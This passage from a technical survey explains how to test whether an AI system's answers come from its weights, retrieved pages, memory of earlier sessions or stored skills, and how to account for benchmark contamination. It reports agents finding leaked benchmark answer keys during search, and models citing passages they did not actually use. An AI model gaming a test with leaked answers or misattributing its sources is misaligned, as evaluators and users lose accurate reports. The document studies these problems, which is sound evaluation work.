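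None of the four methods was designed to produce these labels, so Trinh and colleagues added rules to assign them. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a segment counts as in-context if it has at least a sixth of the total positive score. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule compares each segment's score with the highest score. If the model can fully recover the answer from its weights, a segment needs at least half of the highest score to count as in-context. Under all these rules, the top segment gets the in-context label whenever its score is above zero, even if removing it makes almost no difference.

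The labels treated as correct may also be wrong, because they record which collection a segment came from, not where the model learned its content. A withheld segment may state something the model already knew from pretraining. According to the paper, the questions and answers used in this test came from the training set. If so, the models could have learned the answers directly, without learning the facts in the segments.

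The agreement figures lack a baseline. Two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.32 on the same measure, so the lowest results are close to chance. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since Yuan and colleagues found ContextCite's rankings only moderately stable when they changed the number of removals on a single model. Trinh and colleagues also had no control model fine-tuned on unrelated text, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning in general.

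Fine-tuning let the researchers control what the models learned, but it is an imperfect substitute for pretraining. Three passes through a narrow collection of text may store facts differently from pretraining, where a common fact appears in many forms. Fine-tuning may also change how a model uses its prompt.

The most basic disagreement is about what a score should mean. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards. Trinh and colleagues want a supporting segment to keep a high score even when the model's weights also store the fact, but under the contributive definition a low score is correct if the model can now answer without the segment. Either way, the experiment shows that a score depends on the model as well as the text.

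For a stronger test of the claim, a researcher could invent facts, train the model on half of them and put the other half only in the prompt. Each question would cover one fact, so the model could answer only half of the questions from its weights. Running each method twice on the same model would measure the noise, and testing a second model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much the rankings change for reasons other than learning the facts.

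## Testing search and retrieval

A retrieved page usually reaches the model as text in the prompt, so the tester can remove or change it there like any other passage. Before that, the model has to start a search and write a query, the search engine has to find the page, and the software has to pass on the right part of it. Switching search off removes all of these steps at once, which makes the result hard to interpret.

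### Weights, a fixed collection and live search

Zhang and colleagues propose running the same questions in three settings:

| Setting | What the model can use | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The question, with no documents or tools | The baseline |
| Fixed collection | Search over a saved set of documents that doesn't change | Score minus weights only: the effect of access to this collection |
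| Live search | The web as it is on the day | Score minus fixed collection: the effect of newer and wider coverage, and of a different search engine |

Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly from its weights alone, 70% with a collection saved in June, and 76% with live search. The collection adds 20 points. Live search adds another 6, which may come from pages published since June, older pages that the collection lacks, or better ranking. If those 6 points are all on questions whose answers changed after June, newer pages are the likely reason.

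The fixed collection makes the test repeatable because the same query returns the same passages each time. The tester can also check whether the collection contains the answer. On the live web, pages and rankings change between runs, so two arms may differ for reasons unrelated to the switch. Zhang and colleagues also ask testers to record the collection's version and date, and to save each answer with its citations, the model's confidence and any refusal.

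*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) divides the fixed setting further. A model receives a problem alone, with a list of the concepts needed to solve it, or with documents, and never has web access. The paper defines retrieval loss as the score with the concept list minus the score with the full document set. A model that solves 70% of problems with the concepts and 45% with the documents loses 25 points because it has to find the concepts itself.

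### Four questions about one answer

In any of these settings, the tester needs to answer four questions separately:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Did the system search? | The tool calls in the log |
| Did the search return the evidence? | The text that the search tool passed to the model |
| Did the model use the evidence? | Repeated runs with and without it |
| Does the cited page support the answer? | The page itself |

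Suppose an assistant searches for the Eiffel Tower, receives a page about ticket prices, answers "1889" and links to that page. The page has no evidence for that date, so it didn't supply the answer and doesn't support it.

The log has to contain the text the model received, not just the web address. *REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent in which a summarizer usually condenses each page before the agent reads it, so a page can contain a fact that never reaches the model.

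### What search agents can answer without searching

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measures how much of a search agent's score depends on searching. It starts with four existing benchmarks: BrowseComp, whose questions normally require long web searches; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH; Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions; and GAIA, a test of general tool use.

Six models first answered the questions without any tools. Across the 24 model-benchmark pairs, pass@4 averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. These scores probably overstate how often the weights would supply an answer to someone who asks once, because pass@4 counts a question as correct if any of four attempts is right, and the prompt told the models to guess when unsure. Still, many of these questions don't require a search.

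The researchers then tested what happens when a model can search but can't find the answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which supplies a fixed document library for a subset of BrowseComp. Its labels distinguish documents that contain or support the answer from irrelevant documents and from "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The researchers removed everything that supported the answer and left the rest. Every model did worse than it had with no search at all:

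| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | Pass@4 with evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

They also traced where the agents' queries came from. They counted a query as starting from the model if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and as starting from retrieval if that information first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries started from the model, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. Some of those queries may not have come from the weights, because a model can combine two retrieved clues into a new idea that first appears in its reasoning.

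When a search returned supporting evidence, the researchers counted it as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, the models used between 24.7% (GLM-5.1) and 32.2% (DeepSeek v3.2) of such results. The measure misses evidence that a model uses later or without mentioning it, and it can include evidence that a model mentions only to reject.

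### Choosing the baseline

For MiniMax M2.5, the estimate of how much search contributes depends heavily on the comparison. Its pass@4 with tools was 73.0%, which is 28.5 points above its closed-book score of 44.5% and 65 points above its score of 8.0% with the evidence removed.

| Comparison | Difference in points | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|---|
| With tools − closed-book | 73.0 − 44.5 = 28.5 | What search adds to a model that would otherwise answer from its weights |
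| With tools − evidence removed | 73.0 − 8.0 = 65.0 | What supporting documents add to a model that is searching |
| Evidence removed − closed-book | 8.0 − 44.5 = −36.5 | What fruitless searching costs |

The figures are consistent, since a gain of 65 points and a loss of 36.5 make a net gain of 28.5. A company deciding whether to pay for search would look at the net gain. Someone studying how the agent behaves during a search would care more about the 65 points, but that figure is less reliable. The score with tools came from the live web, while the score with evidence removed came from the fixed library, so some of the 65 points may reflect the change of search environment.

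The fair comparison would use the same library with all its documents in place. If MiniMax scored 60% in that test, the supporting documents would account for 52 points and the change of environment for the other 13.

The model got between 28.5% and 55.5% of the questions right only when it had tools. The figure is 28.5% if, with tools, the model still got right every question it had got right without them. It is 55.5% if the two sets of correct answers overlapped as little as possible, sharing only 17.5% of the questions. Neither 28.5% nor 65% can therefore be read as the share of questions that the model answered because of search. Results for each question would show where in the range the figure lies.

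### Reliance on memory or distraction

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the collapse in the evidence-removed test to reliance on memory. According to the paper, a model forms a guess from its weights, searches for confirmation, and doesn't fall back on the guess when it finds none. The query tracing fits this explanation, but the scores alone don't establish it. A model that ignored the search results and answered from its weights would have kept most of its closed-book score. The average fell by 20 points, so searching must have stopped the models from giving many answers they could have given without it.

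Distraction could produce the same result, because the remaining library included hard negatives that may have led the models to plausible wrong answers. The instructions also differed between the arms. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to a candidate and make their best guess, whereas the default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. Under the search prompt, a model might produce the right candidate in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer because it couldn't verify it.

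A few more arms would help separate these explanations:

| Extra arm | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Closed-book, with the search prompt's warning against speculation | A large fall from the original closed-book score points to the instructions |
| A search tool that returns nothing | A score near the closed-book level means that having a search tool is not the problem, and points to the documents |
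| A library with irrelevant documents but no hard negatives | A much higher score than with hard negatives points to distraction |

The transcripts would also help distinguish the two explanations, though both may apply, even to the same question. If the correct answer appears early and the model later replaces it with a name from a hard negative, distraction is the better explanation. The paper's account is more convincing if the model drops the correct answer after several searches fail to confirm it.

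### Questions about recent facts

To prevent models from answering from their weights, the researchers built a benchmark called LiveBrowseComp. Its 335 questions depend on facts published in the 90 days before they built it. They drew these facts from databases of news, films, games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, leaving out widely reported events. Reviewers discarded a question if older pages could replace all the recent ones in its chain of evidence, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

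All the models scored below 2% closed-book. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, 13.8 to 35.8 points below their scores on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem harder to research, since people who had not helped write them solved 31%, compared with 30% on BrowseComp. A plausible reason for the lower scores is therefore that the models' weights lack the relevant knowledge. Another plausible reason is that the agents all used the same search service, which may cover obscure new pages poorly.

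The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 was last of the 11 on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. GLM 5.1 led the open models on BrowseComp with 68.0% but scored 33.9% on LiveBrowseComp's new questions, below DeepSeek v3.2's 37.6%. A high score on an older benchmark may partly reflect what a model knew before it searched.

These questions are useful for attribution mainly because models score low on them closed-book. When a model gets one right with search on, the weights alone are very unlikely to have supplied the answer. The benchmark dates from May 2026, and FinCutBench's measurements for GPT-6 Astra don't fall to their lower level until June. Because this advantage fades over time, the tester should repeat the closed-book arm with every newer model.

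### REDSearcher with and without tools

Chu and colleagues also compared models with and without tools on the four older benchmarks. Their own agent, REDSearcher, scored lowest when none of the systems had tools. With tools, it scored 42.1% on BrowseComp and 80.1% on GAIA, and its average of 51.6% over the four benchmarks was the best among open agents of its size.

Chu and colleagues consider REDSearcher's low score without tools consistent with less reliance on memorized facts. They designed its training to reduce that reliance by discarding any question that a model could answer without tools. But REDSearcher has about 30 billion parameters and some of its rivals have several hundred billion or more, so its weights may simply store fewer facts. Testing the model without tools before and after this training would help separate the effects of training and size. A model that scores low without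 tools may still use facts stored in its weights when it can search.

*LiveBrowseComp* recommends the gain from tools as a better measure of search ability than the final score. However, a model that already knows many answers has less room to gain. In the paper's experiments, tools added 28.5 points to MiniMax M2.5's score on BrowseComp and 49.4 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, but MiniMax could gain at most 55.5 points and DeepSeek 79.6. The gains are 51% and 62% of those maximums, a much smaller difference.

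### When the search finds the test

A gain from search can also be misleading because many benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, study what happens when an agent finds them. They distinguish three levels of contamination:

| Level | What the agent finds | How they detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | A search result whose address points to the benchmark or a site that hosts exam questions | They match addresses against a list of patterns |
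| Question-context leakage | A page with the question or its source passage, but not the correct answer | They divide the longest stretch of text shared with the question by the question's length |
| Explicit answer leakage | A page with both the question and its correct answer | Another language model judges whether the page gives the answer |

On one benchmark, the detector for leaked answers found 83.3% of the cases that people had identified and raised no false alarms. The list of addresses covers only known sites, so the method probably misses some metadata leakage.

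The main tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, on six medical benchmarks. The agent found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, and to between 1% and 8% on the other five. It often gave tentative answers while it searched. On MedMCQA, these were right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% just after. The comparison counts missing answers as wrong, which exaggerates the change, but it is good evidence that the agent used what it found.

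The effect on the overall score is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4 points on 149 biology, chemistry and medical questions from HLE. This matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 (24.8%) and on the 77 with no detected leakage (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three questions, which could add at most 2 points.

The remaining gap may exist because the two groups of questions differ in difficulty. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent was less accurate when its search results included benchmark sites, perhaps because it searches more on harder questions and so is more likely to find the benchmark. Rerunning the same questions with benchmark pages blocked would give a better estimate.

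A model may also find an answer online that it could have given without searching. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so its weights were enough to answer nearly all the questions.

If an agent copies an answer key it finds online, the answer still came from the web. Such contamination invalidates only the further conclusion that the agent worked out the answer from ordinary pages.

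An agent can find a benchmark's answers during a test, even if the benchmark was published after the model's training cutoff. The answers may be online or in the agent's working environment, for example in the version history of the code it has to repair. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that this kind of contamination is specific to one run of one model, so the tester has to check the transcript of each run.

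A fixed collection keeps the agent off the open web, but it also needs screening for leaked answers. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources, found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed.

### Why a correct citation is weak evidence of use

A language model usually writes a citation at the end of a sentence, after it has written the claim. It can take a date such as "1889" from its weights and then cite whichever passage best matches the sentence. Some systems generate an answer without sources and then search for pages that support it, so those pages can't have caused the answer.

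*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited passage supports the answer (corroborative), and faithful if the model also used the passage to produce the answer (contributive). The paper uses "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from its weights and then cites a passage that matches.

One study tested whether Command R+, a model Cohere trained to give answers with citations, cites documents it didn't use to produce its answer. The researchers added a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to another document and asked the question again. The phrase alone did not support the claim. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if the document was relevant but previously uncited.

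Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted words. They define the effect as:

attributable rate = rate of citing the passage with the planted words − rate of citing it without them

In the main version of the test, the researchers copied four words from the model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that claim. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

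On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the citation moved in this way for 52 of 371 claims, or 14.0%. The rates were 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on other web pages. Without the planted words, the rate was zero on all four sets.

In another version of the test, the researchers planted the words in a passage the model had already cited for a different sentence. In the control, without the planted words, the model cited these passages 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected passages it already cited. With the planted words, it cited them somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90% of the time, which would look like very frequent post-rationalization without the control.

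Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None had a detectably lower rate than the original model. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so the agents may still have improved slightly. One agent, R-Search, was 3.0 points worse on the web-based set.

These experiments show that matching words can lead a model to move its citation to another passage, but this is not always a fault. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer from the passages may be following its instructions by citing it. A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from the weights. The model may have taken the answer from the supporting passage, which stayed in the prompt, and attached the wrong citation number.

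The tester therefore still needs an ablation to find out whether a cited page affected an answer. The tester has to block every copy of the fact, as with text in the prompt, and also run the search again.

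## Testing memory carried over from earlier sessions

An assistant's memory of earlier sessions is harder to control than a retrieved page, whose exact contents a tester knows after editing it. The software selects what to save, may rewrite it later, and often keeps the original conversation too, so the tester has to account for every copy that could reach a new session.

### Planting a fact in one session and asking in another

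Suppose the tester tells an assistant, "I'm cataloguing the Orvane Reading Room, and the librarian there is Tessaly Brandt." Later, the tester opens new sessions and asks who the librarian is, under four conditions:

- memory on
- memory off, with the saved item still in place
- memory on, after deleting the saved item
- a fresh account that never received the fact

The fact has to be something the product would save. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail of every conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists subjects that Claude leaves out of memory by default, such as health, religion and politics. The tester can ask the assistant to remember the fact, then check the memory settings to confirm that an entry exists.

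| Memory on | Memory off | Item deleted | Fresh account | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The answer depended on the saved item |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Another copy survives, and the memory switch blocks that copy too |
| Right | Right | Either | Wrong | The switch leaves a channel open, such as chat search or custom instructions |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The software didn't save the fact, or the model didn't receive or use it |
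| Either | Either | Either | Right | The model can guess the name, or the name has leaked, so the other results are unusable |

A response cache can produce the results in the second and third rows, so the tester should rule one out first. In the fourth row, an entry in the memory settings shows that the software saved the fact. The software may still not have searched for the fact, since OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when that is likely to improve the response. Asking "Who did I say the librarian was?" should make a search more likely.

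Each condition needs its own planted fact, because an answer given with memory on enters the chat history, where a later session may find it. Alternatively, the tester can ask in a session that reads memory but doesn't add to it, such as the "Personalized" temporary chat described in OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. The "Unpersonalized" version doesn't read memory, so it can serve as the memory-off condition. It also drops custom instructions and plugins, so the tester should use neither in any condition. Saving either kind of temporary chat turns it into a regular chat, which no longer stays out of memory.

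### Which switch closes which channel

A "memory" setting may control only some of the ways earlier sessions reach a new one. Claude, for instance, has separate switches for memory entries and for searching past chats. Its incognito chats are not saved to memory or chat history, but Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that Claude can still see the user's profile preferences and styles in them. In Gemini, Google groups several channels under Personal Intelligence, which a user can turn off for one chat.

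The table gives the settings for ChatGPT and Claude as of late 2026. The Gemini row follows Google's description from March 2026.

| Setting | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Reference chat history" off | Use of information from past chats | Saved memories |
| ChatGPT: "Reference saved memories" off | Use of saved memories and of past chats | Custom instructions, which are separate from memory |
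| ChatGPT: Personalized temporary chat | Creating or updating memories | Existing memories, custom instructions and plugins |
| ChatGPT: Unpersonalized temporary chat | Reading and writing memories, custom instructions, plugins | Limited use of earlier context for safety |
| Claude: "Pause memory" | Reading and writing memory entries | Search of past chats |
| Claude: "Search and reference chats" off | Search of past chats | Memory entries |
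| Claude: memory off for one chat | Memory and past-chat search in that chat, and saving from it | Other chats can still find this one by searching |
| Claude: incognito chat | Reading and writing memory, and later searches of this chat | Profile preferences and styles |
| Gemini: Personal Intelligence off for one chat | Past chats, the user's instructions, connected apps | Other chats can still draw on this one |

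In ChatGPT, turning off the saved memories setting also turns off the chat history setting. A tester can therefore isolate saved memories by turning off chat history, but to isolate chat history, the tester can leave both on and delete the saved memory, so that only the old conversation contains the fact. Some accounts have a newer version of memory that keeps a running summary, and these settings may not appear there.

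In Claude, the tester can store a fact only in the chat history by stating it in a chat with memory off. If Claude gives the fact in a later chat with search of past chats on, the search almost certainly supplied it. Claude shows these searches as tool calls, so the tester can confirm that one took place.

Memory can also affect an answer through web search. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a user's location, to improve its search queries. Testers should therefore turn off web search in every condition, or they may attribute to the web a result that depended on memory.

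The source labels under an answer are useful clues, but they can be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI says its Sources panel may not show every factor that shaped a response. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says Gemini can display the label "Your saved info" by mistake.

### Why a deleted fact can survive

A sentence about Tessaly Brandt can be stored in a saved entry, a summary and the original conversation. Deleting it from one may leave it in the others.

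In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation doesn't delete the saved memories made from it, or vice versa. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps. Turning memory off isn't enough, because ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats when the user turns it back on.

Claude's current memory also keeps entries after the user deletes the conversation they came from. The older version, which a few organizations still use, summarizes past conversations, and Anthropic said the summary would reflect a deletion within 24 hours. Two testers on different versions could therefore follow the same steps and get different results.

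Google tells Gemini users to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the app it came from, since either can supply it again. A fact may also persist in a form the user never wrote. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists chat summaries and "personalized insights" among the content that Gemini generates and Google collects.

To find out whether an assistant can recall a fact from its saved memory entry, the original conversation, or either one, the tester can plant three facts in three separate conversations. The tester then deletes only the saved entry for the first fact, only the conversation for the second, and both for the third. If the assistant can still give the first two facts but not the third, either copy is enough. Deleting both copies of a single fact one after the other would be misleading, because the answer would disappear only after the second deletion,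 regardless of the order.

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option can make a deletion test look successful, because it reduces references to the information but leaves the source in place. Deletion can also take time. When a user turns off chat history in ChatGPT, OpenAI schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, and a change in an app connected to Gemini may take days to affect answers. The tester should ask again after a month before concluding that a fact was not deleted.

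If the assistant can no longer give the name, the test shows only that the fact has stopped reaching the model. The company may still hold a copy. OpenAI, for example, may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

### Questions about order and date

The name "Tessaly Brandt" could come from a full record of the conversation or from a short entry such as "Librarian: Tessaly Brandt". To find out which, the tester has to ask for a detail that a short entry would probably leave out.

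Suppose the tester mentions two invented events in separate sessions:

- On 4 May, the tester writes that the reading room replaced its lamps on 30 April.
- On 11 May, the tester writes that it received an atlas on 22 April.

The atlas arrived first, but the tester mentioned it second. This makes it possible to separate memory of the events from memory of the sessions:

| Question | Correct answer | What the assistant needs |
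|---|---|---|
| Which happened first? | The atlas | Entries that keep the dates of the events |
| Which did I mention first? | The lamps | The order of the sessions |
| When did I tell you about the atlas? | 11 May | The date of the session |
| What were my exact words? | The original sentence | The original text |

An assistant that answers only the first question correctly has probably kept the facts but not the record of the conversations. One that answers the first three correctly may have the full record, or only short dated entries. The last question is the best test of whether the original text reached the model, especially if the sentence contains a phrase that is hard to guess.

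A guess about the order of two events is right half the time, but five events have 120 possible orders, so one correct answer is strong evidence against guessing. The tester can also change a fact, for example by announcing a new librarian, and then ask who held the post before. A summary that the software keeps up to date may have dropped the old name.

A model can answer wrongly even when it has the record, because models also make mistakes in reasoning about dates. As a control, the tester can paste both conversations, with their dates, into a single prompt and ask the same questions. If the model fails there too, the fault is not in the memory system. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) lists LoCoMo and LongMemEval among existing benchmarks that cover long-history recall, questions about time, and changed facts.

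### Comparing responses with and without one memory

Many saved items are preferences, which shape a response without appearing in it word for word. In *ConMem*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a good restaurant for a vegetarian colleague. The assistant wrongly saves that the user is vegetarian, and three weeks later it steers the user away from a steakhouse for their own birthday.

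ConMem is a method for deciding whether an assistant should store an item. It first writes three test requests. One is a request where the item should help, one is a request where it should make no difference, and one changes the person, time or setting so that applying the item could do harm. The model answers each request once with the item and once without it. Two further judgments follow:

1. A quality judge chooses the better response or declares a tie. It sees the responses in random order and doesn't know the item or which response had access to it.
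2. An attribution auditor sees the item and both responses. It decides whether the model used the item in a way that materially changed the response, and whether the effect was useful, unnecessary or risky.

An item gets credit for improving a response only if the auditor finds a useful effect and the judge prefers the response written with the item. ConMem scores the item on each request and stores it if the average is positive. If the average is zero, another judge decides. An item that scores +1 for helping on the first request, 0 on the second and −1.5 for a risky effect on the third averages about −0.17, so ConMem rejects it.

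Separating the two judgments helps with attribution because a response may be better for reasons unrelated to the memory, and a memory may change a response without improving it. On 1,079 items that users had marked as worth storing or not, the full method had a macro-F1 of 65.3%, compared with 59.9% without the quality judge and 52.4% without the attribution auditor. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the two kinds of item, giving both equal weight even if one is more common.

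The method's accuracy of 75.2% is only three percentage points above what a rule that stored everything would have scored, since users wanted to store 72.2% of the items. ConMem rejected just 39.3% of the items users didn't want. The items also came from synthetic conversations.

These scores measure agreement with users about what to store, so they don't show that the auditor is right about what caused a difference. The auditor compares only one response of each kind, and the version with the item also came with an instruction to use it only where appropriate, which could have changed the response. To measure cause, a tester should repeat the runs, keep the instruction in both conditions and use an unrelated item as a placebo. ConMem's second request is worth keeping as a negative control, because an item about diet shouldn't change the answer to a question about spreadsheets.

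### Hidden markers in coding tasks

DreamBench-SWE needs no judges because success depends on a planted fact. In an early session, a coding agent may learn that all future exports from a module must contain a particular marker. In a later session, it has to write the export code, and an automatic test passes only if the marker matches exactly. The markers are random, and neither the later prompt nor the files available to the agent contain them.

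Singh ran 180 later sessions in each of four arms:

| Arm | Sessions passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 21 | 11.7% |
| Event records kept word for word | 82 | 45.6% |
| Event records plus organized notes made from them | 83 | 46.1% |
| Mem0, a hosted memory service, set to store text literally | 97 | 53.9% |

All three memory arms did significantly better than the arm without memory. Keeping the raw records raised the pass rate by 34 points, which is good evidence that information from earlier sessions reached the agent and affected its code. The 21 passes without memory show that some tasks didn't require it. In an earlier round, agents without memory scored so close to perfect in two of the benchmark's ten categories that there was too little room for improvement.

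The differences among the memory arms are much weaker evidence. Adding organized notes produced one more pass. In the earlier round it produced 95 passes against 89, a difference that was not significant. Mem0's lead over the raw records depended on the method of analysis. Singh doesn't claim that any memory system is better than another, or that they are equally good.

The experiment also can't measure how much of the result was due to exact wording. Mem0 normally extracts facts from a conversation instead of storing its text, so a comparison with that setting would have tested whether the gist is enough. Singh excluded that setting before the evaluation because it failed a technical check.

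More than 40% of sessions failed even in the best arm. A failure could mean that the software didn't retrieve the marker, or that the agent received it and didn't use it. Checking whether the marker was in the text sent to the model would distinguish the two. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem similar to the second within single long tasks, where agents break requirements that may still be in their context.

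### What retrieval logs can show

An operator with thousands of past sessions on file may want to learn which memories helped without running new experiments. A retrieval log lists the memories the software fetched in each session and whether the session succeeded. The operator can use it to rule out memories that never reached the prompt, since they can't have contributed through the prompt. In *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, Behnam (2026) examines when such a log can also show how much each memory contributed.

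The simplest version of the model gives each memory a value, meaning the amount it adds to the chance of success. The baseline is the chance of success with no memories. For a session that retrieves memories A and B:

expected success = baseline + value of A + value of B

Suppose an agent has four memories and retrieves each of the six possible pairs once. Six results look like enough to find five unknowns, the baseline and four values. But if we add some amount s to every value and subtract 2s from the baseline, each prediction rises by s for each of its two memories and falls by 2s, so nothing changes. Here are three sets of numbers that differ only in this way:

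| | Version 1 | Version 2 (s = 0.1) | Version 3 (s = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Value of A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Value of B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value of C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Value of D | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Prediction for A and B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Prediction for C and D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The other four pairs match as well. Memory D is useless in the first version, helpful in the second and harmful in the third, and we can't tell from the log which version is true. The log does determine the differences between values, so A is worth 0.1 more than B in every version.

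Repeating the pairs thousands of times would make the six averages more precise but would not resolve the ambiguity. Behnam's theorem extends this to any fixed number of memories, k. If every session retrieves exactly k memories, adding s to each memory's value and subtracting k × s from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged, so even a much longer log can't determine any memory's value. In the example, one session that retrieves a single memory would resolve the ambiguity, because the three versions predict success rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 for A alone.

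Systems normally retrieve a fixed number of results, and many benchmarks also give each question its own memories and ask it once. Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 benchmarks and found that the log didn't determine the value of any memory in any of them. If a method assigns each memory a value from such a log, the data therefore don't determine those values, but ordinary statistical software will produce them without a warning. This problem doesn't invalidate the benchmarks' accuracy scores, which measure whether the whole system answers correctly.

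Behnam's own method, LEDGER, reports a value only when the log determines it. It also makes future logs more informative by varying how many memories the agent retrieves and giving about 40% of the places to relevant memories that the agent has rarely retrieved. In a test on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the share of memories with a determined value rose from 0.001 to 0.797. All the questions used the same store of memories.

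The system that scored 0.001 also varied the number of memories, but that was not enough. It always took the top three, five or eight results from the same ranking, so the top three for a question always appeared together and there was little in the log to distinguish them.

LEDGER's retrieval lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 2.6 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.2) because rarely used memories sometimes displaced useful ones. On LoCoMo, where ordinary retrieval missed most of the evidence, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Neither figure includes the loss from putting all the memories in one store, which was 15.7 points on LongMemEval.

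The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Expected success depends only on the question and the set of memories retrieved.
- Memories don't interact beyond a chosen group size. The experiments on real data set this size to one, so each memory adds its value separately. That fails if the agent needs two notes together, such as a locker code and an instruction to type it backwards.
- The choice of memories is unrelated to how hard the question is. Search normally violates this, and a memory that it retrieves mostly for easy questions will look more useful than it is.
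- For the confidence intervals, the choice of memories doesn't depend on earlier successes and failures.

The theorem about a fixed number of memories holds even when memories interact. But a determined value can still be wrong as a causal claim if the third assumption fails.

The theorem doesn't apply to a direct deletion experiment, because deletion changes how many memories the model receives. The tester asks the same questions with A and B in the prompt, then with B alone. Subtracting the second result from the first cancels the baseline and the value of B, leaving the value of A. In the table, this difference would be 0.3, 0.4 or 0.2, depending on which version is true. Question difficulty can't explain the difference because both arms use the same questions. If the memories interact, the difference measures A's contribution when B is present, which is still a valid causal effect for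 that prompt.

The software can undo this advantage by filling the empty place. If the tester deletes A from the store and the agent retrieves D instead, the experiment compares the pair A and B with the pair D and B. The difference is 0.3 in all three versions, so the experiment measures how much better A is than D. To measure the value of A itself, the tester has to remove it from the prompt after retrieval and leave its place empty. A planted fact is safer because the only replacement that can supply the name Tessaly Brandt is another copy of that fact.

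## Testing stored procedures and skills

Evidence that an agent used a stored procedure comes mostly from its actions, such as the order of its steps or a check it makes before finishing. Suppose a skill includes an instruction to run the tests before editing anything, and a coding agent does so. The agent may have followed the skill, or it may run the tests first on every task because its training data contain many examples of programmers doing that. Most useful procedures are harder to trace to an earlier session than an unguessable name like Tessaly Brandt, because they are sensible enough that a capable model often produces them unaided.

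The tester therefore has to measure how often the agent takes the same steps without the skill. Success rates alone can miss a skill's effect, since a skill may halve the time a task takes without changing how often the agent succeeds.

### No experience, the raw record and the skill

The basic comparison has three arms, all on the same tasks:

| Arm | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| No experience | The task alone |
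| Raw record | The task and the trajectories of earlier attempts, sometimes cleaned up |
| Skill | The task and instructions distilled from those same attempts |

Without the raw-record arm, a tester who finds that a skill helps can't tell whether distilling the earlier work mattered or whether any access to it would have helped as much.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, ran all three arms on three benchmarks of command-line and tool-use tasks. They chose tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and for each task they made six sets of five trajectories, ranging from five successes to five failures. From each set they produced a cleaned workflow record and a skill file, and the agent attempted the same task again with one or the other.

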